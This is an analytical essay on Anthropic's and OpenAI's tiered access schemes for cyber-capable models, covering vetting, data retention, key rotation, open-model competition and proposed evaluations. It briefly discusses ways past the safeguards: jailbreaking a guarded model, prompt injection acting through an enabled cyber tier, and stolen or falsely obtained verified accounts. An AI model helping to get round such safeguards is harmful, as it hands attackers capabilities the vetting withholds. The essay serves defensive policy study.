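| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

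No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified penetration tester is still subject to the usual biology blocks. Anthropic also warns that approved users' legitimate requests will sometimes be refused.

Opus and Sonnet need these tiers as well because the general models are catching up with the restricted ones. On CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking skill listed on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% and the earlier Mythos 5.1 scores 61.7%. Opus 5.5, a general model, scores 67.6% with its safeguards off. A developer that restricted only its Mythos models would therefore have given everyone a model that is better at hacking than Mythos 5.1.

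Anthropic monitors use as well as checking applicants. By default, it stores all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can look for misuse that a single request wouldn't reveal. This includes traffic on Fable, so if a shop built its chatbot on Fable, its customers' messages would be stored too, though Anthropic says it doesn't train on them. Some organisations are exempt from storage and can remain exempt in the cyber programme, which leaves Anthropic with less to examine if one of them misuses its access.

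Defenders can also benefit without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. The customer can't ask the model to write an exploit. Like removing a tool from an agent, this limits what anyone controlling the account can do. The results can still help an attacker if they list flaws in somebody else's code, so the provider has to check whose code it is scanning.

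### OpenAI's trusted access

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI started a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers. The scheme is now part of a product range called Daybreak, with two approved tiers. The comparison below uses the two companies' help pages.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
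|---|---|---|
| Tier open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| What that tier unlocks | Defensive work on the newest models, including Mythos 5.2 | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models |
| What organisations can add | Offensive testing, in two higher tiers | Daybreak Red, with fewer refusals on newer models and access to specialised cyber models |
| Use in customers' products | With separate approval, if customers can't prompt the model | Not allowed under Daybreak access; a separate partner programme exists |
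| Stored data | 30 days by default, with some exemptions | Approval doesn't exempt a customer from storage |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in what individuals can get. An independent researcher approved by Anthropic can use its strongest cyber model for defensive work. If OpenAI approves the same researcher, they still get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, because only organisations with Daybreak Red can relax them. Using GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval in addition to Daybreak Red.

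OpenAI is stricter about when the extra access is active. It says that approval alone does not reduce refusals. An administrator also has to enable the access for particular users or projects, and the switch in OpenAI's coding app is off by default. The cyber tier can therefore stay off during routine work, which limits what a prompt injection can do.

### Stolen accounts and false applications

A verified account is valuable to an attacker because it comes with weaker safeguards, so both companies have tightened their login rules. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI requires individual members to pass a government ID check and use a physical security key. A stolen password is therefore not enough to get into the account. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply.

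Programs log in with API keys, and someone who copies a long-lived key can use it for months. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting static keys in that tier. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn API keys off in Anthropic's developer console. Anthropic enforces these rules through the console, which keeps a workspace inactive until it complies. For other requirements, such as background checks on staff, Anthropic relies on the customer's word.

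A developer can cancel a verified account immediately, but only after it notices a problem. Both companies forbid customers to give outsiders access without approval, but a firm that secretly did so would look much like one doing a lot of its own security work.

Identity checks establish who an applicant is but reveal little about what that person will do. Anthropic may ask individuals for a photo ID and a live selfie, so an impostor would need someone else's ID and a convincing face. A real security professional with bad intentions would still pass. The higher tiers also require evidence of past work and prior authorisation for each test, and their caps of 75 and 25 users limit how many people a careless approval could let in.

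### Small firms and foreign researchers

Stricter checks keep out more impostors, but also defenders who can't produce the paperwork. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one piece of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw. A small firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A skilled two-person company founded six months ago would have to wait, and an individual can't apply for this tier.

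The delay matters because these models save a lot of time. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a blog post about running into Anthropic's new safeguards in April, Helton (2026) writes that AI agents greatly speed up research and test code for red teams. A firm without access has to compete with firms that have it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it also decides the second application.

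Foreign defenders also risk having a government withdraw their access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In June, Anthropic restored Mythos to US organisations while it was still negotiating access for its international partners. Specialized Access still depends on a joint review with the US government, even though a foreign power grid may need testing as much as an American one. The programme does admit some foreign organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access before the controls. But a hospital outside the US would be unwise to depend on one restricted American model for its defence.

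### Open models and the time that tiering buys

Vetting users can't control access to a model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K2.7. Anthropic pointed out in its defence of Fable that this model reproduced everything in the Amazon report. An attacker who wanted only those results would have no reason to steal a verified account or find a jailbreak.

Tiering therefore protects only the skills that the restricted model has and freely available models lack. In the Amazon case, the restricted model apparently had no such skills. Its advantage may be much larger for harder work, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack, but it will shrink as open models improve. Anthropic has always described restricted access as a way to gain time, and that time is useful only if defenders fix the flaws they find.

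The Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. On 8 October, however, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A flaw that a defender has found remains dangerous until it is patched, and someone using an open model may find it in the meantime.

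### Evidence that would show whether tiering reduces harm

The count of vulnerabilities shows that giving Mythos to defenders was useful, but not that withholding it from everyone else prevented any attacks. The second claim is much harder to test.

The most direct test would have skilled outsiders attempt the same attack tasks with different models. Suppose they complete 60 of 100 tasks with Mythos, 25 with the best open model, and 27 with Fable after doing their best to jailbreak it. Mythos then lets them complete 35 more tasks than the open model does, and Fable's safeguards prevent 33 of those. If the testers completed 55 tasks with the open model, even perfect safeguards could prevent only five. The test should let Fable pass flagged requests to its weaker substitute, as it does in normal use, and testers should repeat it whenever a strong open model appears.

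Investigators of real attacks could also record which model the attackers used and how they got access to it. If a large share of attacks came through verified accounts, that would show that the vetting approves too many attackers. A small share would be ambiguous, because attackers might have failed to get verified or might have found an open model good enough.

The benefit to defenders is easier to measure. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview from April and about 150 more joined from June, so a researcher could compare how quickly the two groups fixed serious flaws and how often attackers broke into their systems. Anthropic chose the first group for its importance, so the comparison would be fair only if the researcher could match similar organisations across the groups. Red Team Access could allow a better comparison because it now has more applicants than Anthropic can review on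 time. If Anthropic admitted equally qualified applicants in random order, comparing those already admitted with those still waiting would give a reasonable estimate of the benefit of access. A few weeks might be too short to show a difference in break-ins, but could be long enough to show one in repairs.

Outsiders would also need to know how many legitimate requests the gates block in each profession, and how many applicants each company rejects, broken down by the applicants' organization size and country. Neither company's help pages give these figures.
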